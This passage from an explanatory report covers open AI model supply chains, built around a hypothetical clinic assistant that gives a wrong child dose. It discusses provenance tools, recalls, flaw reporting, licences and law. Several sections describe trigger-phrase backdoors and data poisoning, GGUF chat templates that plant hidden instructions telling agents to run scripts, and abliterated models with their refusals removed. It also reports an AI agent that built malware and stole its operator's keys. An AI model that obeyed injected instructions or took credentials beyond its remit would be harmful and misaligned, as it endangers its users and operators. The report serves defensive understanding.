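- **Human oversight.** A nurse approves each request before it goes out.
- **Auditability.** The firm keeps a record of the question, the documents the assistant retrieved, the answer, and the version of the model.
- **Interruptibility.** The receptionist can stop the assistant without calling the firm.

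Permissions take the least work to maintain of these safeguards, because software enforces them every time. Approval takes staff time with every request, and a nurse who has approved two hundred correct answers may not read the next one closely. The firm should probably require approval only for the few actions that could hurt someone.

Logging lets the firm find out how many other parents got the same answer, and whether the number came from a leaflet or from the model, though it doesn't prevent the first mistake. But the logs will contain health information, so patients lose some privacy. Partnership on AI recognises this tension and also warns that monitoring takes continuing resources, which a small company may struggle to provide.

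Medical transcription shows why product controls have to fit the product. François and colleagues cite research on speech-to-text tools that doctors use to record consultations. Some of the tools inserted racial comments, violent language and treatments that nobody had mentioned. A general content filter might catch the racial comments and violent language, but an invented, plausible treatment looks like an ordinary medical note, so the doctor has to compare the note with what was said.

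If the firm gives its model file to another company, none of these controls go with it, and that company has to set up its own permissions and approval step. The controls also don't restrict anyone who downloads the hobbyist's model and runs it at home.

### Who could have protected the parent

Several parties in the clinic's chain could have stopped the wrong dose or limited the damage. The costs below are invented but realistic in scale.

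| Fault | Safeguard | Who pays | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misplaced decimal point in the dose table | A pharmacist checks all 600 rows before publication | The volunteers | 10 hours, once |
| Training on the dialogues weakens the refusals | Add examples of refusals, then test and retrain | The university | Several days; the model may refuse some harmless questions |
| The merged model arrives without a filter | Include the guard model and instructions for using it | The hobbyist, and the firm that runs it | An hour of her time; slower answers |
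| The model gives doses that no leaflet contains | Answer only from approved documents | The firm and the parents | Some setup work; fewer answers |
| A wrong answer reaches a parent | Send dosage questions to a nurse | The clinic | About 174 hours a year |
| Nobody knows who else got the wrong dose | Keep logs | The firm and the patients | Secure storage; some loss of privacy |

The company's most sophisticated options would have done little here. Filtering its own training data couldn't remove a mistake that the university added later. Change-resistant training might have preserved the base model's refusals, but a request for a child's dose is a normal question that the model was never trained to refuse. A staged release would only have delayed the university by a few weeks. The company may still need these measures to guard against misuse, which is their purpose.

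To estimate the nurse's hours, suppose the assistant gets 1,000 questions a week, 50 of them about doses. If a filter sends her 96% of the dosage questions and, by mistake, 2% of the other 950, she gets 48 dosage questions and 19 others. At three minutes each, the 67 questions take about three hours and twenty minutes a week.

Two dosage questions a week still get past the filter, or 104 a year. If parents ask equally often about 200 drugs and the model is wrong about one of them, about one wrong dose reaches a parent every two years, assuming the nurse catches the other errors. Without the filter and the nurse, 13 would reach parents each year. However, ten hours of a pharmacist's time at the start would have prevented this error at every clinic that uses a model trained on the dialogues. The volunteers would have had to arrange those hours, and they gain nothing from the firm's sales.

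The firm's one cheaper option is to add a list of approved doses, written by a pharmacist, to the documents the assistant searches. This can work because a model can use information supplied with a question, the same ability that weakens data filtering as a protection against misuse. The model may still sometimes give the dose it learned in training, so the firm would have to test the assistant with the list in place and repeat the test whenever the recommended doses change.

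## Tracing components and correcting faults after release

Suppose the firm never adds the list of approved doses, and the assistant tells a parent to give a child ten times too much of the drug. A pharmacist notices in time and calls the clinic. The firm can block dosage questions the same afternoon, but other products may give the same wrong dose, and nobody has a list of those products.

The food industry handles this problem with batch numbers. As Sheh and Geappen describe, a manufacturer has to record the supplier and batch of every ingredient. If someone finds a contaminated jar, the manufacturer can tell the supplier, who can warn everyone else who bought from that batch. Jars made from other batches can stay on the shelf. A recall therefore needs records that trace a jar back to its ingredients, and an ingredient forward to the other jars that contain it. For open models, records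 of which components went into a model are patchy, and there are very few records of which other models use the same component.

### Following the wrong dose

The firm first checks its logs and finds that no leaflet matched the parent's question, so the dose must have come from the model. It then puts the same question to the two models the hobbyist merged and to the base model, and only the university's model gives the wrong dose. The university's model card links to the dialogues, so the firm searches them for the drug's name and finds the misplaced decimal point.

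The error can be traced only because all the earlier models are still available and the university linked to its data. If the error had been in the company's private training data, tracing would have stopped at the base model.

The volunteers correct their table the next day. That doesn't change any model already trained on the old table, so they also have to find those models. The host can show them which model cards name their dataset and how often people have downloaded it, but not who those people are. If somebody has copied the dialogues into a larger collection under another name, the volunteers won't find the models trained on that collection.

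Then they have to reach the makers. The university answers its email, but the hobbyist may no longer read messages about a model she made in an afternoon. Even if she does, she can't warn the firms that downloaded it because she doesn't know who they are.

If they hear about the fault, the university has to retrain and retest its model, the hobbyist has to merge and compress again, and each firm has to test the new file before using it.

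Suppose the university, the hobbyist and a second firm that uses her model each have a 70% chance of hearing about the correction and acting on it. A repaired model has to pass through all three, so it has a 34% chance (0.7³) of reaching the second firm's customers. But if the volunteers publish a warning where the second firm can read it, the firm has a 70% chance of acting on it whatever the hobbyist does, and it can block dosage questions without waiting for new weights.

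A faulty component can spread into other models and applications. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found the names of 3,757 of these models in public code on GitHub, and at least one flagged model in each of 1,239 hosted applications. People had also used 136 of the flagged models to make 419 derivatives. One flagged text classifier had 24 derivatives, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. The warnings did not follow the original models into code, derivatives or applications.

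These figures may overstate the danger, because the database flags risky file formats as well as deliberate attacks, and the model that appeared most often in code is one Hugging Face uses for software tests. But Nguyen and colleagues could find only the derivatives whose makers had declared a parent, so 419 is probably too low.

### Names, hashes and signatures

Several tools can help the volunteers find affected models, but each answers a narrower question than "who has our mistake?"

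| Tool | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared base-model field | Which parent the uploader names | Parents left blank, or named wrongly |
| File hash | That two files are identical | Any copy that someone has changed |
| Signature | That the holder of a certain key approved this file | Faults the signer overlooked or planted; stolen keys |
| Bill of materials | Which components its author lists | Components the author didn't know about |
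| Ancestry inference | That two sets of weights probably share an origin | Many merges; models that share only training data |
| Weight watermark | That a model probably descends from a marked one | Marks that later changes erased |

The base-model field takes an uploader a few seconds to fill in and lets a host draw a family tree of models automatically. It is the best tool for finding large numbers of derivatives, but it depends entirely on what uploaders enter. Lu and colleagues found that even experts often couldn't identify the exact parent afterwards for models in their difficult sample.

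A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. Two files with the same hash are identical for practical purposes, even if their names differ. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the volunteers could use hashes to find exact copies of the university's model on other sites, but not the hobbyist's merged version.

A signature links the hash to a person or organisation. The publisher signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the university had signed its model, the hobbyist would have known that nobody had tampered with it on the way, but the dose would still have been wrong.

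Recording a hash also lets a firm keep using the exact version it has tested, so that an upstream change can't enter its product unnoticed. Because this keeps out corrections too, the firm needs somebody to look for warnings.

### A bill of materials for the clinic

A bill of materials brings this information together in a list that software can search. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. Both originally described ordinary software but, according to Sheh and Geappen, have since added fields for a model's training data, origin, licence and integrity; SPDX groups its fields for models in an AI profile. Sheh and Geappen compare a bill of materials to the list of ingredients on a food package and a model card to the nutrition label.

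A short bill for the clinic's assistant could look like this, with invented entries:

| No. | Component | Supplier | Version | Made from | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinic assistant | The firm | 2.1 | 2, 7, 8 | Commercial |
| 2 | Merged model, 4 bits per weight | The hobbyist | Hash 9f2c… | 3, 4 | Not stated |
| 3 | Medical fine-tune | The university | 1.0, hash a41e… | 5, 6 | Open |
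| 4 | Plain-language fine-tune | An account with no real name | Unknown | 5, unknown data | Unknown |
| 5 | Base model | The company | 1.0, hash 77b0… | Data not public | Company's own terms |
| 6 | Doctor-patient dialogues | The volunteers | 1.2 | Original records | Open |
| 7 | Leaflets and opening hours | The clinic | 3 March | – | Clinic's own |
| 8 | Chat window, search and instructions | The firm | 2.1 | Software libraries, listed separately | Various |

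When the volunteers announce that version 1.2 of the dialogues contains a wrong dose, the firm's software can search for that version and find it in line 6, so nobody at the firm has to remember that the university used the dialogues. The firm can also see from line 4 that it would never hear about a fault in the plain-language data.

The firm has to investigate to write line 6, because the hobbyist's page doesn't mention the dialogues. If each party published a bill for its own release, the next party could import it and add a few lines, but it would also import any mistakes or omissions. The firm could then end up with a bill that looks complete but leaves out the dialogues.

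Experience with ordinary software suggests that adoption will be slow. *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found problems with the tools for generating bills of materials, with data privacy and with keeping the bills up to date, as well as a lack of tools for analysing them. A community group under the US cybersecurity agency CISA is working out which fields in a bill need to change for AI. TAIBOM, a British project, aims more broadly to cover everything from training data to a system's outputs and to check claims about quality, but when Sheh and Geappen described it in 2025, it handled only a single neural network.

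### Reading ancestry from the weights

If the records are missing, the weights may still provide evidence of a model's origin. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative tends to resemble its parent. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct family trees from weights alone and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently.

Comparing two models takes little compute. A host could compare a single suspicious file with the roughly 1,500 mainline models that Lambert and Brand count. But mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive every day.

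The methods also work worst on models like the hobbyist's. Most assume that a model has a single parent, but hers has two. They are poor at measuring how much each parent contributed and at tracing distilled models, which may have a different architecture from the original. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can make it even harder to trace.

Two developers could train unrelated base models on the same dialogues containing the wrong dose. Both models would learn the mistake, but a comparison of their weights might show no relationship.

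A weight watermark is a mark that the developer puts into the model before release, such as an unusual answer to a secret question or a faint statistical pattern across the weights. The hobbyist's file has been through three of the four changes that Casper and colleagues report can make current watermarks undetectable: fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantization.

False matches matter too when there are millions of models. Suppose a test wrongly matches one unrelated model in a thousand, and a host runs it on 3 million models, of which 200 are real descendants. Even if the test finds all 200, it also produces about 3,000 false matches, so only one match in sixteen is real. The host could use the list to decide which models to examine, but it shouldn't send a warning for every match.

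A stricter approach would have a developer prove mathematically how it trained a model, for example that it left out a certain dataset. This currently takes too much computation for large models. Casper and colleagues found no mention of any provenance technique in the technical reports of the popular open models they reviewed in late 2025.

### When one contributor plants the fault

The volunteers made an honest mistake, but the table would look the same if one of them had moved the decimal point on purpose, an attack called data poisoning. If a contributor had instead planted a backdoor in the model that a trigger phrase activates, a pharmacist could check all 200 drugs without using the phrase and find nothing wrong.

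A signature doesn't help much against someone who is entitled to sign. Open-source programmers learned this from the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Yang and colleagues describe the backdoor as the end of a years-long social engineering campaign that exploited a tired maintainer and a community's trust.

Some model files can do damage before the model is even used. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that pickle, a common format for weights, can run any code hidden in the file when someone loads it. The newer safetensors format was designed to avoid this. But people who run models on their own computers often use a third format, GGUF, and in November 2026 it emerged that attackers were using it too.

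On 26 November, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two methods of attack. Both rely on the chat template, a small program inside the model file that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. The template can add instructions the user never sees.

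An account called Mir2k attached a Windows Trojan to the end of two model files, where the usual programs don't read. The models worked normally. A few days after uploading them, the account changed their templates so that each answer began with a command. Anyone who copied and ran the command would start the Trojan, which could steal saved passwords. Anyone who had downloaded the files before the change had the Trojan but not the template that produced the command.

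The other account, timdedid, targeted agents. Whenever a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false instruction to download and run a script. A parent asking "What is the right dose?" would have triggered this. The clinic's assistant couldn't have run the script, because the firm never gave it a tool for running commands.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. But on the same day, another host, Ollama, still offered a model file with the same hash as one from those repositories, and the file's page showed 173 downloads. Copies also remained on people's own computers.

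The five repositories had 2,428 downloads, but nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. The word "victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong, because one person can download a file several times and may never run the command. Five in 3.27 million is a very small share, though the scan looked only for certain tricks in one format.

In a second case that came to light the same week, the security company JFrog found a supposed version of Llama whose files contained a credential-stealing program but no weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). An AI agent had built it and had stolen its own operator's keys while testing it. Hugging Face gave no warning about another fake model from the same account. It disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of real victims.

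### What the host can check

The university, the hobbyist and the firm have never spoken to one another, but they have all used the same host, so the host is the only place where a single check or notice could reach most of the chain.

Hugging Face scans files each time someone changes a repository. If it finds an unsafe file, it warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The scans cover every file according to that documentation, and every public file according to Cisco, which supplies the scanning, but KIberblick reports a 2 GB limit. Such a limit would matter a great deal, because a model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 GB even at 4 bits per weight.

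Scanners can also give different results for the same model. JFrog also scans models on Hugging Face, and its *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that JFrog's verdict and the host's "Dangerous" label don't always match. Code inside a model file is sometimes harmless, so a strict scanner raises false alarms and a lenient one misses attacks. Neither would flag a table of doses, because it contains no code.

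Gated downloads would help more with the clinic's problem. A gated repository lets people download a model only after they accept conditions, which can include giving contact details. If the hobbyist had required those details, she could have written to every firm that downloaded her model. But registration puts some people off, and somebody has to protect the list of users. It also records only the first download, so it misses copies passed on to colleagues.

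When the university marks its model as faulty, the host could also place a warning on every derivative that declares it as a parent and alert the owners. The base-model field already contains the information needed to do this. This would miss undeclared derivatives, and the host would need some way to stop people from attaching false warnings to a rival's model.

Relying on one host has its own risk. *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Hugging Face confirmed in July 2026 that an AI-powered cyberattack had hit it. An intruder who could change a model file could probably also change the hash displayed beside it, so publishers of important models should also post their hashes elsewhere.

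### When to take a model down

It is easy to decide to remove software that steals passwords. Many other cases are harder because a model is both content and a tool, as Gorwa and Veale (2024) argue in *Moderating model marketplaces*. A model can contain illegal or private material memorised in training, which poses a problem similar to moderating a photograph. But people can also use it to produce new material, good or bad, and a moderator can't tell from the file what they will produce.

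Their leading example is GPT-4chan. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful internet forum, let it post there over 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy for such a case. The company's chief executive first suggested the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors try it with one click. Staff later blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used this one to study how to detect hate speech.

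Gorwa and Veale found hosts relying on licences, restricted access, automated moderation and policies developed in public. Hugging Face now has a content policy, which forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but applying it is still difficult. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the platform held more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber", meaning that someone had edited out its refusals. Another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same maker stayed up behind an access gate, as did other developers' models advertised for attacks, and the company didn't explain why it treated them differently.

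There is a case for leaving such models up. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals says that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine", and security researchers have legitimate uses for such a model. But hosting these models spares less skilled criminals the work of removing the safeguards. A rule that depends on the label makes little sense, since an uploader can keep the same weights and choose a milder name.

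The clinic's model wouldn't break any of these rules. If the host deleted it anyway, the firms already using it would lose the page where they might have found a warning. For an accidental fault, it seems better to stop new downloads but keep the page, with a warning and a link to the corrected version at the top.

### Reporting a fault so that others can act

All of this depends on somebody noticing and reporting the fault. In March 2026 NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues. According to Spoiled Lunch's *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026), the report sorts monitoring into functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. At the clinic, a pharmacist's weekly check of answers would come under functionality, and checking whether the nurse still reads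 what she approves would come under human factors.

NIST (2026) mostly describes problems rather than solving them, and it leaves open questions such as how often to monitor and how to combine automatic checks with human ones. In the clinic's chain, the volunteers will never learn about a wrong answer unless the firm writes to them.

Open-source software has a well-tested routine for passing on such news. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* describes how Drupal, a system for running websites, handles security flaws. Someone reports the flaw privately, and the security team prepares a fix before it tells site owners, in a public advisory, to upgrade. Many flaws also get a CVE number, an identifier in a public register that software can check automatically. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that three flaws in Hugging Face's diffusers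 library that could let a malicious model run code on a user's machine received CVE numbers in July 2026.

The routine has gaps even for software. Yang and colleagues describe "silent fixes", in which a project repairs a flaw without a CVE number, so companies that rely on the CVE register never learn that they need to update. The equivalent for models would be the volunteers correcting their table without telling anyone.

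The CVE system was built for software and hardware flaws, and a wrong dose that a model learned from a table doesn't fit it well. Keeping a security flaw quiet for a few weeks denies attackers a chance to use it, but nobody is waiting to exploit a wrong dose. Every week of silence puts more children at risk, so the volunteers should publish a warning at once, even if nobody has a corrected model yet.

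Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. It calls for a standard report form, legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, and shared infrastructure for sending reports to all the parties affected. The shared infrastructure would matter most to the clinic's chain, because a flaw in one developer's model may also exist in others. Legal protection is still uneven. Casper and colleagues note that some open developers take part in flaw bounties, but some major ones don't consistently promise to protect good-faith testers.

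Incident reports and flaw reports overlap but aren't the same. The pharmacist's call concerns an incident, in which an assistant gave a particular parent a dangerous answer. The volunteers need a report of the flaw, which exists whether or not anyone has asked about the drug. An invented notice could cover both:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected | Doctor-patient dialogues, versions 1.0 to 1.2; possibly any model trained on them |
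| Fault | One child's dose is ten times too high |
| Known incidents | An assistant gave the dose to a parent; a pharmacist noticed, and nobody was hurt |
| How to check | Ask the model five times for this drug's dose for a child of 15 kg, and compare the answers with an official source |
| Until corrected | Block dosage questions, or send them to a nurse |
| Corrected versions | Dialogues 1.3; the university is retraining its model |

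The instructions for checking may be the most useful line, because a firm that has never heard of the dialogues, and whose model came without a model card, can still ask the model the question and see whether it answers with the wrong dose.

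## Licences and use policies as a way to pass duties on

The volunteers can publish a notice about the wrong dose, but nobody has to act on it. The university, the hobbyist and the firm have signed no agreement with the volunteers or with one another. A licence is one of the few tools that can bind people its author never meets, and some developers use licences to pass on safety duties along with permissions.

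### How a licence reaches strangers

By default, copyright law forbids copying someone else's work. A licence gives permission to anyone who meets its conditions. Someone who copies the work but ignores the conditions has no permission, so the owner can sue for infringement even if the two have never been in contact. A US appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008. Henderson and Lemley (2024) add in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that this reasoning applies only to terms tied directly to the copyright permission. Other terms are ordinary promises, which the owner has to enforce under contract law.

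A licence condition can also set the terms under which the next person licenses their version. Under the GPL, a "copyleft" software licence, anyone who distributes a changed version has to offer it on the same terms, so the duty passes to each later distributor, even if they don't know each other.

An acceptable use policy lists the uses that a developer forbids or restricts. It can bind users if the developer includes it in a licence or terms of service that they accept. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) covers the policies of 30 developers and identifies 127 different restrictions. Only eight developers restricted medical advice. Developers of open models forbade an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for developers of closed models, possibly because a developer loses little by banning a use if it can't enforce the ban.

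### What each kind of terms demands

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people do almost anything with a model, but anyone who redistributes it has to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. These duties concern credit and legal clarity rather than safety.

Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, include a list of forbidden uses. Under the OpenRAIL versions, anyone may download and change the model, but whoever redistributes it or a derivative has to impose at least the same restrictions, which *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) describes as passing "from license to license". BigCode, the research project behind the code-writing model StarCoder, also requires anyone who shares a modified version to supply a model card at least as good as the original (*The BigCode Project Governance Card*, Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023).

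Some companies write their own community licences. Meta's Llama licences include a use policy that forbids, among other things, the unlicensed practice of medicine. They also require users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims over their use of the model. The Llama 3.1 licence requires the name of a derivative model to begin with "Llama", which gives later users a visible but rough record of its origin.

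Other developers publish a use policy separately from the licence. Google's model cards for Gemma refer to one. Alibaba announced a use policy for Qwen in 2025, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in Qwen's model cards or licences.

If the company had released its base model under each kind of terms, the university's duties would have looked like this:

| Terms on the base model | What the university must do when it publishes its version | What they mean for a dosage assistant |
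|---|---|---|
| MIT | Include the licence text and the company's copyright notice | No restriction |
| Apache 2.0 | The same, and mark the files it changed | No restriction |
| OpenRAIL | Impose at least the same use restrictions; BigCode's version also requires a model card as good as the original | The version for the image generator Stable Diffusion forbids providing medical advice |
| Llama 3.1 licence | Pass on the licence and begin the model's name with "Llama" | Forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine |
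| Stand-alone policy | Nothing, unless the licence refers to the policy | Depends on the policy, which may not bind anyone |

A ban on medical advice would cover the firm's assistant even if every dose were right. Meta's clause is harder to apply, because the clinic employs licensed doctors but none of them reads the answers. Neither clause requires anyone to check the dose table. BigCode's documentation duty might have helped more, because the hobbyist would have had to provide documentation that matched the university's card, which links to the dialogues. The firm would then have had a reason to look at them.

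In the current chain, the company released its model under its own terms, the university put an open licence on its derivative, and the hobbyist stated no licence. If the company's terms forbid medical advice, the firm can't learn that from the hobbyist's page. The missing licence also doesn't let the firm use her work however it likes, because the owner of a copyrighted work keeps all the rights unless they license it.

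Klyman found it unclear how to combine two models' use policies when the models are merged. The hobbyist doesn't even know the terms of her second model.

Of the 500 most-downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined, 85.0% had a stated licence and 61.4% had a permissive one. The models with a use policy were the 17.8% with custom licences that include use restrictions and the 3.4% in the Gemma family.

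### What happens to the light duties

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, tested whether people meet even the modest conditions of permissive licences. They started with 1.92 million Hugging Face models in August 2025, kept those with at least one "like", and added the models they descended from. They linked models to datasets through the fields that uploaders fill in, then searched GitHub for Python programs that load these models. After dropping projects with no stars, they had 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application.

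The licence check covered only the 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application all had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label. This permissive subset contained 1,015 datasets, 4,077 models and 16,408 applications.

| In the permissive subset | Lacked the full licence text | Had both the text and a copyright notice |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 96.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 95.8% | 3.2% |
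| Applications | 8.1% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Only 7 of 462 releases from 15 prominent ones had both the text and the notice. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that the platforms' design contributes to the gap. GitHub's users expect a licence file in every project, while Hugging Face's users mostly just name a licence in the model card.

The next test started from the few models that had both, because an application can't preserve a notice its model never had. Applications kept the model's copyright notice in only 121 (5.75%) of the 2,104 links between these models and applications. The applications came from the full set of chains, not only the permissive subset.

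The 5.75% figure probably understates compliance among application builders. Many of their programs may contain only the model's name and download the weights when they run, in which case it is debatable whether they redistribute the model. The test also looked for the exact wording of the notice, so it missed builders who gave credit in other words. The missing licence texts are harder to excuse, although a court might accept an MIT label as permission even without them. Both results describe an unusually well-documented part of the ecosystem, since only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declared their training data.

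People can also attach a licence that they have no right to grant. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of 232,270 chains, gives this example and reports that 62.3% of the chains included at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence.

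The follow-up tracked what kind of licence each component had. Permissive terms carried over from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases. AI-specific licences, which include RAILs and the Llama licences, carried over in only 4.2% of steps from model to application. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 had a different kind of licence from StarCoder's. Some of their developers may have followed StarCoder's rules anyway, because a licence on GitHub often covers only the application's own code. But someone who sees only that licence won't learn which uses StarCoder's developers forbade.

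### How restrictions fade in derivatives

The university and the hobbyist changed a model instead of building an application on it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this part of the chain in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. From 2.14 million Hugging Face repositories, they identified 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions and 133,812 descendants within ten steps. They then used a program to search each descendant's licence for such restrictions.

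The share of descendants with visible restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. On the fitted curve, about 59% of direct derivatives still show restrictions, falling to 35% after two steps and 20% after three. The university's model is one step from the company's and the hobbyist's is two, so on average a restriction would more likely than not have disappeared before reaching the firm.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could determine from public evidence which rules applied to a model. They define the "governance horizon" as the depth at which this is possible for fewer than 20% of models, and they put it at seven steps, where the share was 9%. The share was already only 38% after one step, though it rose above half at some of the next few depths before falling again. The models counted as having a clear answer include derivatives whose permissive licences openly contradict their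 parents' restrictions.

Merging seems to weaken restrictions slightly. When some parents had restrictions and others didn't, 6.6% of merged models had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents with known terms had restrictions. Differences in the models' ages may explain part of this gap.

Licence terms persist better in ordinary software than in models. Xu and colleagues scored how restrictive licences were among Python packages that depended on GPL software. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.42 within two steps of dependency, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. This score measures something different from the ethical-use test, so the comparison is loose. Xu and colleagues still offer a plausible explanation, which is that software packages list their dependencies in a form that programs can read, while a model's weights come with no such list.

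A host could improve matters, but how much depends heavily on the rule it chooses. In simulations, copying the strictest known parent's terms to models without a licence didn't change the horizon when enforcement was below 50%. Many families of models have no licence anywhere upstream to copy. Requiring terms for every model, with restrictive ones as the default, moved the average horizon to almost 20 steps at 75% enforcement, though individual runs ranged from 8 to more than 30. A restrictive default would also limit the use of some models whose makers never wanted any limits.

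Software can detect some cases where licence duties aren't passed on, without new rules. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats a lineage as incompatible if a model under a Responsible AI License (RAIL) has a direct derivative under another kind of licence. A host could run the same check whenever somebody uploads a derivative.

None of these studies shows that the legal duty has disappeared. Xu and colleagues measured what the public can see, and a restriction may still apply after everyone has stopped mentioning it. The firm could therefore be breaking terms it has no practical way to find.

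### Whether a court would enforce them

Henderson and Lemley argue that US copyright law probably doesn't protect model weights. Copyright requires a human author, and a training program sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Developers choose the data and the method, but that resembles giving instructions to a commissioned artist. The US Copyright Office doesn't regard such instructions as authorship when someone prompts an AI model. Weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't cover a procedure or method of operation.

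The best counterargument is that courts protect compiled software, which is also a string of numbers that few people can read. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. A developer could instead claim copyright in the training data as a creative compilation, but most of that data comes from other people, and scraping everything available takes little creativity. Chae and colleagues found no settled precedent on the question in 2026.

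If copyright does not protect model weights, permissive licences lose little of their effect, because people could copy the weights anyway. Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) and community licences lose much more, because their restrictions work best when the developer has the right to withhold permission.

The developer could still rely on contract law, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who clicks "accept" before a download can't easily deny having agreed. US courts are more sceptical of "browsewrap" terms, which sit behind a link that users don't have to open. The hobbyist, however, got her model from the university and never dealt with the company. Even a RAIL may not close this gap. Klyman cites an argument that a licensee has no duty to enforce the restrictions against the next party, and that the original developer can't sue that party. Some US courts also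 refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows.

Use restrictions also conflict with open-source licensing. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source licence can't restrict the fields in which software is used, so a licence that bans medical advice doesn't qualify, even if the ban is sensible. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) lack the Initiative's approval for this kind of reason, and describes them as useful but not enough on their own to govern downstream harm.

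Apache 2.0 gives broad permission, lists all its conditions for redistribution, and doesn't require anyone to accept further terms. Chae and colleagues conclude that it leaves no room for a separate use policy. On that reading, a company that downloads a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 may do things that Alibaba's policy forbids. Copyleft licences forbid extra restrictions, so somebody who merged a GPL model with a RAIL model probably couldn't satisfy both licences.

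Developers have done little to settle these questions. By December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of none that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, despite clear breaches such as people using open image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent. San Francisco's City Attorney, not the models' developers, sued website owners over such images. Meta did send takedown requests over unofficial copies of Llama in 2023, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the requests.

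### Why people may comply anyway

Terms can change behaviour even if nobody sues. Klyman expects companies to follow use policies because breaking them carries legal risk. Developers who want as many business customers as possible may avoid such policies, since a customer's cautious legal team could recommend a model without restrictions. This concern suggests that customers take the terms seriously. A lawyer for the clinic's supplier might advise against a restricted model because of a small chance of a lawsuit, even if she didn't expect the developer to win.

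Licences can also set norms. Pistilli and colleagues argue that programmers treat the MIT licence and the GPL as statements about how to share, which most people respect whatever the legal details. They hope that people will come to respect use restrictions for AI in the same way. They worked at Hugging Face, which co-led BigCode, so they have a stake in the idea, but it is consistent with Klyman's point that most ordinary users have no wish to do what the policies forbid.

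Both replies are more convincing for the firm than for someone planning a crime. They also depend on people seeing the terms, which becomes less likely with every derivative. There is hardly any evidence on how often a policy changes what a company builds. Klyman found little public information even about how developers enforce their policies.

A use policy can also shift blame without making anyone safer. Henderson and Lemley report that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though their developers' terms restricted such uses. If the company's terms forbid medical advice, it could say that the firm broke them, although the company's own model had never refused a dosage question and the parent would be no better protected.

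Jewitt and colleagues advise developers who need compliance to combine the licence with a contract or gated access. If the university had required users to accept its terms before downloading, the hobbyist would at least have seen them. The university could also have written a more useful condition than a ban, such as a duty to repeat the warning about unchecked doses and give a contact address.

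Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators, not companies, to decide which uses to forbid. They point out that companies also use their terms to keep out competitors, for example by banning the use of a model's answers to train a rival. California's AI Transparency Act combines legislation with licence terms. Developers who license a generative system must require licensees, by contract, to keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer who learns that a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revocation doesn't delete downloaded copies, but the Act itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system, so this duty doesn't depend only on the developer's terms.

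## How the law divides duties

Unlike a licence, which binds only the people who accept it, legislation applies to anyone who fits its definitions, even a hobbyist who has never heard of it. The EU AI Act has detailed definitions for a chain like the clinic's. It regulates models and finished systems separately and puts most duties on the provider, the party that places a model or system on the EU market under its own name.

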